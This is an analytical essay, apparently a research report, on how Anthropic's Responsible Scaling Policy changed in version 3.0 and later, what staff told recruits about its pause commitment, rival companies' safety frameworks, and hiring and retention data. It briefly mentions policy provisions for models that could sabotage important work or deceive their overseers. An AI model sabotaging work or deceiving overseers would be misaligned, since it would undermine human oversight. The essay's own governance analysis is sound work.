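Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including the most powerful states, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security around SL4, a level RAND, a research organisation, defined for protecting model weights from states. Anthropic's own plan for the same stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and checks on how its models behave. The plan is mostly a list of work, and Anthropic could complete all of it without being able to make the argument it recommends for every developer.

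The recommendations also ask developers to argue that a model is safe, whereas earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls. Arguments can include evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the list, but they make it harder for an outsider to say that a company has broken a commitment. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Someone who chooses a job because of such a framework has to trust the people who will judge the arguments.

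Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause and its promise to keep risks below an acceptable level. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the promises it still makes unconditionally. They also point out that version 3.0 has no threshold for automated AI research as low as the one in version 2.2. Under that earlier version, a model able to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic did add a category for models in a position to sabotage important work, and promised to report on that danger.

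Anthropic kept the protections already in use. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 defences against chemical and biological misuse, whatever other companies do. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for reporting violations and the yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns.

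Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", though it will publicly grade its progress towards them. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it has not released, and explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks.

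If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals are already creating similar risks, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with theirs and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The new policy is stricter on this point than the old footnote, under which the company would only have consulted the trust.

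Version 3.0 also contains three pledges about competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match their protections and delay until it can.
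- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's pledges to delay apply when delaying would put it at relatively little disadvantage, either because it is well ahead or because everyone else is being careful too. They do not cover a race in which Anthropic is level with at least one careless rival, which is the situation it gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

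### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic and Karnofsky agree that the old policy worked well up to ASL-3. To meet that standard, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. It found it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost.

For the higher levels, Anthropic had hoped for government help that had not come, and safety had made little progress in federal politics. Anthropic also quotes RAND's judgement that SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

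In version 2.0, Anthropic had agreed to treat a model as dangerous whenever the company could not show otherwise, which made these problems worse. It could meet this requirement at ASL-3, and did so after the inconclusive biology tests. At the next level, an equally inconclusive test would have required defences that Anthropic did not know how to build, so it would have had to pause. This helps explain the wrong incentives that Karnofsky complained of, since honestly admitting that a test was inconclusive could have halted the company.

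Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would violate the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund consider three other options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause later, but that would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Williams and Freund preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment and explain why.

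They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises than it did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would depend on what rivals do, so the race between companies may explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but not why it offered so few firm promises in its place.

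The timing partly supports the company's account. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Changing the policy before the commitment forced a choice was more honest than waiting until a pause was due, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment.

### Was it ordinary iteration?

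Anthropic describes the policy as a "living document". Karnofsky says he always thought of the original as a first version and that anyone inventing a new kind of risk management should expect it to change drastically. The 2023 text partly supports him. In it, Anthropic compared the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it", left ASL-4 undefined, and said it would probably amend the policy over time. The amendment rule put no limit on what the board could change.

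But in the same document, Anthropic described the kind of changes to expect, and dropping the pause commitment was nothing like its examples. Adding a safety level or adjusting a test keeps the structure of an if-then commitment, whereas Version 3.0 removed the consequence of failing to meet the condition. The word "most" in Anthropic's forecast left room for an occasional larger change. Still, in 2023 the company said that pausing followed from adopting the safety levels at all, so readers had little reason to consider it provisional.

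The later texts also make it harder to attribute the change simply to learning. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", and the table that followed included ASL-4 security against states. Nine months later, Anthropic said that the requirements at higher levels were very hard to meet alone. A company can learn that much in nine months, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for what became version 3.0 three months before version 2.2 appeared. At least one influential person therefore already thought the policy needed fundamental changes when Anthropic published a version expressing confidence in it.

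The iteration claim has some support, because much of the argument for version 3.0 was already in the 2024 footnote. Version 3.0 also differs less from version 2.2 than from version 1.0. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started from strong protections that Anthropic might lower if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker protections that Anthropic will raise if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic reached a threshold without the protections it considered necessary and did not know what its rivals were doing, the old rules would require it to stop unless the board decided otherwise, while the new rules would allow it to continue.

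That greatly changed what a recruit could expect. Anthropic's own rules allowed the change, but they had led readers to expect a much smaller one.

### What Anthropic changed after version 3.0

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Most were closer to the small updates it had predicted in 2023. On 2 April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the situations covered by the competitor pledges. It described that version's changes as mostly clarifications. The new sentence may reassure people who thought the company had ruled out pausing, but it leaves the decision to the company's leaders.

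Later that month Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This made the reviews more independent, since the company had previously only needed to consult the trust about its choice of reviewers. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It also reduces what most staff can see. Version 3.0 promised unredacted reports to all employees with regular clearance, but Anthropic now promises them only to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. This change matters even though the redactions may be slight, because employees are among the few people who might notice a broken promise.

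The most technical revisions concern the meaning of "highly capable", which determines when the two pledges to delay apply. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic used a numerical estimate of dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing used to train leading models grew about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly 35 times a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be growth of 35 × 35, or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

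Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years' progress in one year. By version 3.4, Anthropic compared progress with both the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to AI research and the rate it would otherwise expect. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by this kind of measure, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. AI must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. Alternatively, a model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

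In July Anthropic decided that it would not count research as dramatically accelerating if AI tools greatly sped it up but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress constant, because that trend might continue. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but it also means that AI could take over much of the company's research without triggering the pledges.

The incentive that Karnofsky disliked therefore remains, though it is weaker. If Anthropic declares a model highly capable, it may still have to delay the model or submit a heavily redacted Risk Report to outside review. Anthropic still decides when a model counts as highly capable, and it has rewritten the definition twice since February.

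### What Anthropic announced and what readers had to find

Anthropic has not described any revision as a weakening, though it has disclosed several changes that reduced its obligations. In version 2.1 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, explaining in the changelog that thresholds do not come in neat groups. It also disclosed that its security standard no longer covered insiders. In version 3.0 it says it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

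Readers had to find other changes by comparing the texts. The most important is the broader escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund traced in a footnote. They also noticed that version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it is now concerned with.

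Karnofsky called the move away from an implied unilateral pause the biggest change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In a long announcement on the day the policy took effect, Anthropic explained what had worked, what had not, and why it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", but did not use the word "pause". In the changelog, it described version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to that announcement. Anthropic did not hide the change, since it discussed in the policy itself what would happen if one developer paused while others continued. But someone who relied on the old commitment would have had to work out from the announcement that it was gone.

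### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's 2023 framework was firmer than Anthropic's in one respect, because it set a ceiling on the risk that could remain after safeguards. The April 2025 revision replaced the four grades of risk with two thresholds, "high" and "critical". A model that reaches the high threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold also needs them during development. The revision also removed persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, from the framework's main risk categories.

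OpenAI's 2025 revision included an escape clause under which it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that relaxing its rules did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's footnote at the time did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, and the footnote could apply before a rival had released anything. OpenAI also mentioned its clause in the announcement of the new framework, where people would see it.

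OpenAI also dropped a general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions given extra training for particular uses, but did not include this in its list of changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out the change.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind had left itself more discretion than either company in the first edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. The second edition, from February 2025, was more specific about security, recommending a level for each kind of dangerous ability, and added a way of dealing with models that might deceive the people overseeing them. But Google DeepMind presented the protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic gave the same reason for separating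 its plans from its recommendations.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind's third edition extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The company also said it would review the safety of models able to speed up AI research before some large internal uses, as well as before public release. Both changes were additions, and the company announced them as such. Because its framework never had a pause commitment as firm as the one in Anthropic's first version, recruits had less to rely on and the company had less to withdraw.

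## What employees and recruits say they were told

A recruit considering an offer from Anthropic in 2024 could read the Responsible Scaling Policy, but would probably also have asked staff how seriously to take it. Several people have since described what Anthropic staff said privately about the policy. Most wrote in the weeks after the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and some recalled conversations from as far back as 2022.

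The most detailed accounts are in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the post in which Karnofsky defended the revision on the day it took effect.

### Habryka's conversations with staff

Oliver Habryka told Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said to him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus, who was tied up so that he could not follow the Sirens. Habryka names few of these employees. He had gone to them because he believed that Anthropic had already broken a separate promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many of them denied that anyone had made that promise. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment, and told him he should hold the company to the RSP's thresholds.

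Habryka also says that employees told him, at most, that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looked like. He says they did not tell him that the company would keep to it only if its rivals adopted something similar. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments on the subject he found clear and consistent over the years. An applicant's impression of the policy may therefore have depended a good deal on which employee she asked.

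Habryka is most specific about security. He says employees told him, at events and in conversation, that Anthropic meant to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Habryka, who describes his security background as amateur, thought this was unachievable and told people that Anthropic would change the requirement before the deadline. He says staff advised him to defer to Jason Clinton, a senior security official at the company, who they said believed it was on track.

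Karnofsky's post makes it easier to believe that staff said such things sincerely. He recalls that employees disagreed even about ASL-3, the level they were working towards at the time. Some thought the aim was to stop sophisticated technical staff with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others thought the requirement was much lower. Employees who disagreed about the target could easily have given applicants different accounts of it.

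Habryka believes these assurances led people into strategic mistakes. He remembers safety researchers and leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, insisting that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China would steal the weights, they would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. Another commenter had discussed the same security goal with funders, policy researchers and people in government, and had never heard any of them mention the RSP. This commenter thought a RAND report and the *Situational Awareness* essays, which predicted that governments would take a close interest in AI, had done more to make the goal popular. Both may be right, since they moved in different circles, but Habryka's circle was evidently not typical of everyone who cared about the subject.

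### The earlier assurance about the frontier

Ruben Bloom, who has worked with Habryka on LessWrong, wrote after the revision that in 2022 people told him "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier" (the most capable AI models in existence) as a reason to worry less. In the post, which thezvi reproduces, Bloom says that once Anthropic abandoned that restraint, "the story for Anthropic's safety was the RSP", and that this assurance had now failed too.

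Bloom says he is describing specific things Anthropic employees told him in conversation to justify their decision to work at a company taking part in the race. He does not say that any of them was trying to hire him, but they would probably have said something similar to an applicant who shared his worries.

People dispute whether anyone at Anthropic ever promised to stay behind the frontier. thezvi shared the impression but allows that the company may not strictly have promised it. Some employees later told another LessWrong writer that staying behind had been a general priority for a time but never an explicit policy. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, attributed the belief to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Habryka had asked around and offered to bet that this explanation was wrong. At least one major investor had come away with the same belief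 as Bloom.

Anthropic first published the RSP, including its pause commitment, in September 2023, so it cannot have influenced anyone's decision to join in 2022. Someone who took a job that year because of the frontier assurance may well feel betrayed now, but by that assurance rather than the RSP.

People who joined later might not have distinguished between the two assurances. One LessWrong commenter recalled reading the RSP while still assuming that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier. They took the RSP as a set of rules for scaling within that limit, and did not notice any sign that the limit no longer applied. A recruit who made the same assumption would have thought she had two protections, and might not be able to say afterwards which had persuaded her.

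### What Hubinger wrote in 2023

Most of these conversations left no public record. The exception is a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, which has become the main evidence in the argument.

The exchange began when a user, Akash, criticised the RSP for not making clear "under what conditions it would actually pause", for how long, or what safeguards would allow Anthropic to carry on. Hubinger replied that it was hard to take Akash seriously, complained of "exceedingly lazy takes", and said Akash had clearly not read the policy. He quoted its pause commitment and said the security requirements alone could trigger a pause. He added that Anthropic had committed to setting further conditions for halting by the time it reached ASL-3.

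In 2026 Habryka quoted parts of this as typical of what he had been hearing. Hubinger answered that he had only been correcting Akash's claim that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause. He said that it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate matter.

The full comment supports Hubinger better than Habryka's excerpt does. The excerpt omits a sentence in which Hubinger said he thought the policy's current conditions and safeguards were "insufficient to prevent AI existential risk", but that calling them unclear was false. Habryka's reply at the time was also mostly about the policy's contents. He sided with Akash because the security conditions did not depend on how the models behaved, so Anthropic could satisfy them whenever it chose.

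Still, Akash had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and an honest answer depends on whether the company's leaders would rewrite the rule rather than pause. Habryka compares Hubinger's defence to a website assuring a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then amending the policy a week later and sharing them. The assurance would have described the policy accurately, but the user would still have good reason to feel misled. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which kept the pause commitment for more than two years and dropped it before, by its own account, a pause was due. But it explains why a reader of the 2023 exchange would have expected more than an accurate summary of Anthropic's framework.

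Hubinger seems to have believed what he wrote, since he was willing to have it tested in public. According to thezvi, he predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause. He and Habryka set up a public prediction market on the question, with no exception for a change in the policy. By April 2026 the market's estimate was about zero. A recruit who asked Hubinger in 2023 would probably have come away thinking a pause was a real possibility.

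In this exchange, an employee who had helped draft the policy treated the pause as a commitment and rebuked someone who doubted it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another Anthropic employee, marked his agreement with the comment. Neither said the policy could not change, and nobody in the exchange was deciding whether to take a job.

Hubinger's post *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) may have shaped expectations more, if only through its title. In it, he disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft the RSP. He welcomed the campaign for a pause in AI development but thought it lacked a coherent policy, which RSPs could supply. In 2026 he said he had always been "extremely clear" that the plan depended heavily on governments turning such policies into regulation. By then he thought such regulation extremely unlikely and advised people to put less faith in RSPs. Someone who remembered only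 the title would have expected Anthropic to pause of its own accord and would not have known that the argument relied on regulation.

It is also unclear how responsible Anthropic is for what its researchers write on forums. Hubinger says on his forum profile that his posts do not represent the company's positions. The disclaimer is fair, but few readers would have taken his view as merely personal. He leads a safety team and helped write the document, so he was a better guide to its meaning than almost anyone else a recruit could consult. He also kept defending it, writing in a comment about Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, that it was false to suggest Anthropic had not defined its next thresholds, because they were "clearly specified in the current RSP".

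### Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge and Thomas's answer

After the revision, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, publicly asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments were "subject to a favourable environment", and whether it had told staff. He pointed out that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable.

He then accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the commitments as firmer than they were, and of benefiting from this. He said they had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit "safety-concerned talent", and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to tougher regulation. He thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the commitments had also helped attract safety-minded investors. He named no recruits and quoted no recruiter, but he asked whether Anthropic disagreed.

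Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely accepted the charge about recruitment in a point-by-point reply that thezvi quotes at length. Thomas wrote that the talk of not pushing the frontier had been "a significantly bigger deal", but that "RSP stuff definitely played some role". Thomas regretted any personal part in this, but recalled being fairly open for some time about considering unilateral pauses relatively unlikely.

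Thomas also thought staff had probably sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics, but considered Hubinger's comment a bad example because Habryka had taken it out of context. Thomas said there had been no moment when Anthropic decided the commitments were conditional, and no secret version of the policy that spelled out how binding it was. Staff had worked from the authors' intentions, something like case law, and drafts that took a long time to finish. Thomas admitted to being one of the employees who had made the policy sound too firm in 2023 and 2024, and so had "acted poorly in hindsight".

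This is the best testimony that the RSP helped Anthropic to recruit. Thomas worked there, could have heard how colleagues talked about the policy, and had nothing obvious to gain by conceding the point to a critic. But the concession is vague. "Some role" could mean that the policy persuaded some people to accept offers, or that staff often mentioned it to people who would have come anyway. Thomas also supported the revision, and someone who thinks the old promises were a mistake may find it easier to admit that colleagues oversold them.

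### The missing recruits

A LessWrong commenter, aysja, made the most direct claim that people relied on the policy. Replying to Karnofsky, aysja said the revision broke a meaningful promise that "many people were relying on, making career decisions on the basis of". Another commenter, on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, said people had based career choices and large donations on the policy. Neither commenter said who these people were or how the commenter knew about them.

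Karnofsky replied that he had seen many such claims and guessed there was at least some truth in them. But he was surprised by how few specifics people had given about "who promised what", or about who had made important plans as a result. He had mostly seen people quote Hubinger's comment, which Hubinger said they had misread. Karnofsky could not recall seeing anything of the kind himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

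His challenge is fair, and the critics have answered only half of it. Habryka and Bloom describe what employees said, and Hubinger's words are public. But Habryka, Bloom, aysja and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't name anyone who took, refused or kept a job because of the RSP, and none of them claims to have done so. Habryka and Bloom were acquaintances of Anthropic's staff, so they can report the assurances but can say little about how these affected applicants.

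The recruits' silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. An employee who joined because of the pause commitment and still works at Anthropic could speak up only by criticising her employer in public or admitting that she stayed after her reason for joining had gone. Someone who turned down an offer because the policy was too weak has little reason to announce it. Karnofsky was also poorly placed to notice recruits being reassured in 2023 and 2024, the years Thomas regrets, because he did not join the company full-time until January 2025.

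Two named people left some record of how the RSP fitted into their careers, and neither joined Anthropic in reliance on its commitments. Hubinger helped to draft the policy as an employee, so he must have joined before Anthropic published it. Karnofsky began advising the company on the RSP about a year after its adoption, then took a full-time job with the policy as his main responsibility, so it plainly affected where he worked. But he was not counting on a unilateral pause, and he began pushing for the revision the month after he started.

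Habryka thinks the larger effect on careers was outside Anthropic. He says evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research became the most prestigious places to work in AI safety because somebody had to build the tests if companies were going to pause when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. He recalls that the case for RSPs seemed central when he talked to people considering joining them and when he assessed grants to both. He estimates that plans of this kind absorbed about 60% of the safety community's talent and funding.

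Karnofsky disputed this, writing that enthusiasm for testing models came before if-then commitments and attracted more resources at pretty much every point, because tests are useful whether or not a company has promised to act on them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said METR's broad strategy had been fairly constant and was mainly to keep the world from being taken by surprise. She also said that her memory was not great and that she might once have put more emphasis on if-then commitments.

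Habryka's figures are rough guesses. He first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around the RSP, but after Karnofsky objected, he accepted that the policy's priorities probably accounted for 15 to 20% of the company's work. His recollection of what prospective METR staff told him is more useful than his percentages. Someone who joined an evaluator assuming that a worrying test result would make a company stop was also relying on the pause commitment, even if they never worked for Anthropic.

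### What careers advisers and interviewers told applicants

Many people who want to work on AI safety take advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers that do good. In May 2024, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who was then the company's head of training. A listener considering a job at Anthropic would have heard a strong case for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and many reservations about it.

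Joseph argued that the policy put the safety teams under the same pressure as the product teams, because Anthropic would lose revenue if a model reached ASL-3 before the protections were ready. He said that someone on a safety team asked him every week or so when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on the model's capabilities rather than a date. He also said that 8% of Anthropic's staff worked on security. These details would have given a recruit some reason to think that the company took its thresholds seriously, whatever it might do if it missed one.

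Wiblin suggested to Joseph that profit-seeking companies might weaken their policies as commercial pressure grew. Joseph accepted that much of the policy was open to interpretation and relied on the good faith of the people carrying it out, and he thought strict requirements would ultimately need regulation. He warned that specifying something precisely, getting it wrong and having to change it could make a policy less credible. He called an immediate pause impractical because only the most careful companies would join. He could imagine supporting one later if tests showed that a model was catastrophically dangerous and serious attempts to make it safe had failed.

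Anyone who listened to the whole interview would have learned that the policy might change and that its supporters did not expect it to be enough, but not that Anthropic might give up the pause commitment altogether. Nobody has shown that Joseph expected this.

Joseph also had advice for people considering jobs that would make models more capable. He said they should ask staff how the work would lead to a better outcome, talk to safety researchers inside and outside the company, and look at the company's record and governance. They should then ask themselves whether they were confident the company would stick to its plan over the next five years. This is sensible advice, but Habryka asked staff repeatedly, and most of them seem to have been surer of the policy than they had reason to be.

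A more sceptical essay shared on the EA Forum listed ways Anthropic had already weakened the RSP, including by dropping its promise to plan for pauses. It urged current and prospective employees to reconsider working on capabilities, or to demand much stronger governance.

80,000 Hours also published an interview with Karnofsky whose summary gives a reason to enter the field that has little to do with companies' promises. According to the summary, safety work used to be frustratingly conceptual but now consists largely of concrete engineering problems on which "you'll know if you solved it". Someone who joins a company for that reason can do useful work there whether or not it would ever pause, and would have lost little when the pause commitment was dropped.

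After the revision, Habryka told people who had built their careers around if-then commitments that this was a good time to reassess and to consider campaigning for laws that would slow AI development directly. Karnofsky thought the lack of political will was an even stronger reason not to campaign for an immediate pause.

### How far to trust these accounts

People who know how something turned out tend to remember having predicted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote after the revision that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the RSP, and invited readers to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A LessWrong commenter searched his published writing for an earlier statement of this view and could not find one. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions in 2024, at a gathering with Anthropic staff, in front of 30 or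 more people. Yudkowsky probably did, but outsiders cannot check exactly what he said or how confidently, and they cannot check Habryka's dozen conversations either.

Some of the confusion about how firm the policy was predates the revision, so hindsight does not fully explain it. Hubinger's comments are from 2023. Another forum user warned, while the pause commitment was still in force, that the RSP left different readers with different expectations. This user imagined the public expecting a pause at ASL-3 and Anthropic replying that it had never said exactly which safeguards it would need.

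The witnesses are also not all independent of one another. Habryka and Bloom have worked together, and thezvi relies heavily on Habryka's account. Habryka approached employees as a critic who suspected them of breaking a promise, so they may have defended themselves by stressing their firmest commitments. They may have been more relaxed with an applicant, or keener to impress her. Thomas's evidence is valuable partly because Thomas is on the other side of the argument and still agrees with Habryka that staff made the policy sound too firm.

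Anthropic's employees have a financial reason to remember the company's promises as less firm. Habryka says the RSP gave senior staff "social license" to work there, and that they are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars and often billions. He would be surprised if they ever said they had been deceived, since they helped write the policy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and a commenter under his post was astonished that so few critics had mentioned his financial interest. Habryka has a different kind of stake in how the promises are remembered. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, and he had predicted that the company would abandon its security requirements, so his warnings look better now if its earlier assurances were firm.

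Documents from the time of hiring would answer Karnofsky's challenge much better than further recollections. If a recruit had written to a friend in 2024 that she was accepting Anthropic's offer because an employee had assured her the company would pause, the message would show what she understood and why she joined. An applicant's notes from a call with an employee would at least record what the employee said. Anthropic could also ask the people it hired in 2023 and 2024 what they had been told, and publish the answers.

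## What hiring data, surveys and experiments show

Individual accounts can suggest that the pause commitment mattered to some recruits, but they can't show how many. Two firms that track careers have published figures covering thousands of AI workers. Both put Anthropic ahead of its rivals at attracting and keeping staff, but their figures show where people worked and don't include their reasons for working there.

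### Who joins, who stays and who leaves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and advertises its talent database, used LinkedIn profiles to compare employers. Among people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% stayed at least two years. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, compared with the reverse, was almost 11 to 1.

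Zeki Data, a British data company, shared more recent figures with Fortune. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Both firms gain publicity from striking findings about famous employers, and neither used the employers' personnel records.

| | SignalFire: still there after two years | Zeki: hires per departure, 2025 | Zeki: yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
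|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | Not given |

The hiring ratio depends heavily on who is counted. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them, far below Zeki's figure of 22. The ratio is also higher for companies that are growing faster, even if they retain staff no better. If two companies each lose 7 of their 100 researchers, and one hires 150 while the other hires 30, their ratios are about 21 and 4.

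SignalFire's 80% retention rate cannot show whether the RSP attracted recruits, because it covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, before the first RSP in September 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) described them as people hired over the last two years, which would mean most joined after the RSP was published, but that description does not match SignalFire's own definition.

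The policy might still have persuaded some of them to stay. Someone hired in January 2023 spent about 15 months of her first two years under it, while someone hired in early 2021 had completed two years before it existed. Anthropic also had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, so its two-point lead over DeepMind may represent only a couple of people.

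Growth also affects the flows between companies, so they are weaker evidence of preference than they appear. Suppose engineers had no preference and moved wherever there were vacancies. The number leaving DeepMind for Anthropic would depend on DeepMind's size and Anthropic's vacancies, and the number going the other way would depend on Anthropic's size and DeepMind's vacancies. The ratio between the two flows would then equal the ratio between the companies' hiring rates (vacancies relative to size). Using Zeki's growth figures as a rough stand-in for hiring rates gives 152 ÷ 27, or 5.6 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Growth alone could therefore account for about half of the 11 to 1 ratio SignalFire reported.

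The same calculation for OpenAI gives 152 ÷ 97, or 1.6 to 1, far below SignalFire's 8 to 1. The calculation is crude, because the two firms counted different people and because a popular company can grow faster. But something besides growth probably drew engineers from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation for safety could have attracted them, although OpenAI had published its own framework by the end of 2023. They could equally have followed former colleagues, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

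### Pay, shares and other reasons to choose an employer

Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, which had been making cash-heavy offers, hired almost as many of them as Anthropic did, though it lacked a comparable reputation for caution.

Nolan asked three current and two former DeepMind staff why people were leaving. They mentioned rivals' pay offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work, a culture of intellectual debate and Claude's popularity with engineers. Nobody in either account mentioned a safety framework. This is weak evidence against the frameworks' influence, because Nolan spoke to only five people from one company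 and SignalFire was writing advice for employers.

Money alone could explain much of why employees stay at Anthropic. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one senior grade of software engineer. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reported that by November its staff were costing more than $100,000 per person per month. Over a year, that is about three times the top of the salary range, so much of it is presumably something other than base pay, such as shares. Employees whose shares may soon be worth millions have a strong reason to stay whatever the RSP says.

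But pay does not explain everything. When Meta made very large offers to individual researchers in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them. He said employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. They may have stayed because they believed in the company's mission, liked their colleagues or expected Anthropic's shares to be worth more than Meta's cash.

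Amodei has reportedly worried about this himself. Fore, citing Axios, writes that Anthropic now asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted they would be unhappy. Anthropic can learn only so much from the answers, since most applicants can guess what it wants to hear, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. But applicants also learn something about Anthropic from the question. Its interviewers were still asking recruits to imagine the company abandoning its AI ambitions for safety six months after it removed its general pause commitment from the RSP.

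A survey of AI workers would have to avoid the same problem. Few people at Anthropic would deny that safety mattered to them, so a more useful survey would ask which other offers they had, and which they would have taken if Anthropic had never promised to pause.

### Looking for a change after February 2026

If many employees had relied on the pause commitment, some might have left when Anthropic dropped it, and some applicants might have gone elsewhere. The public figures show no sign of large-scale departures. Zeki's data on departures from DeepMind cover twelve months, starting before the revision and ending well after it, and Anthropic was the most popular destination over the period as a whole. Several well-known DeepMind researchers joined Anthropic that summer.

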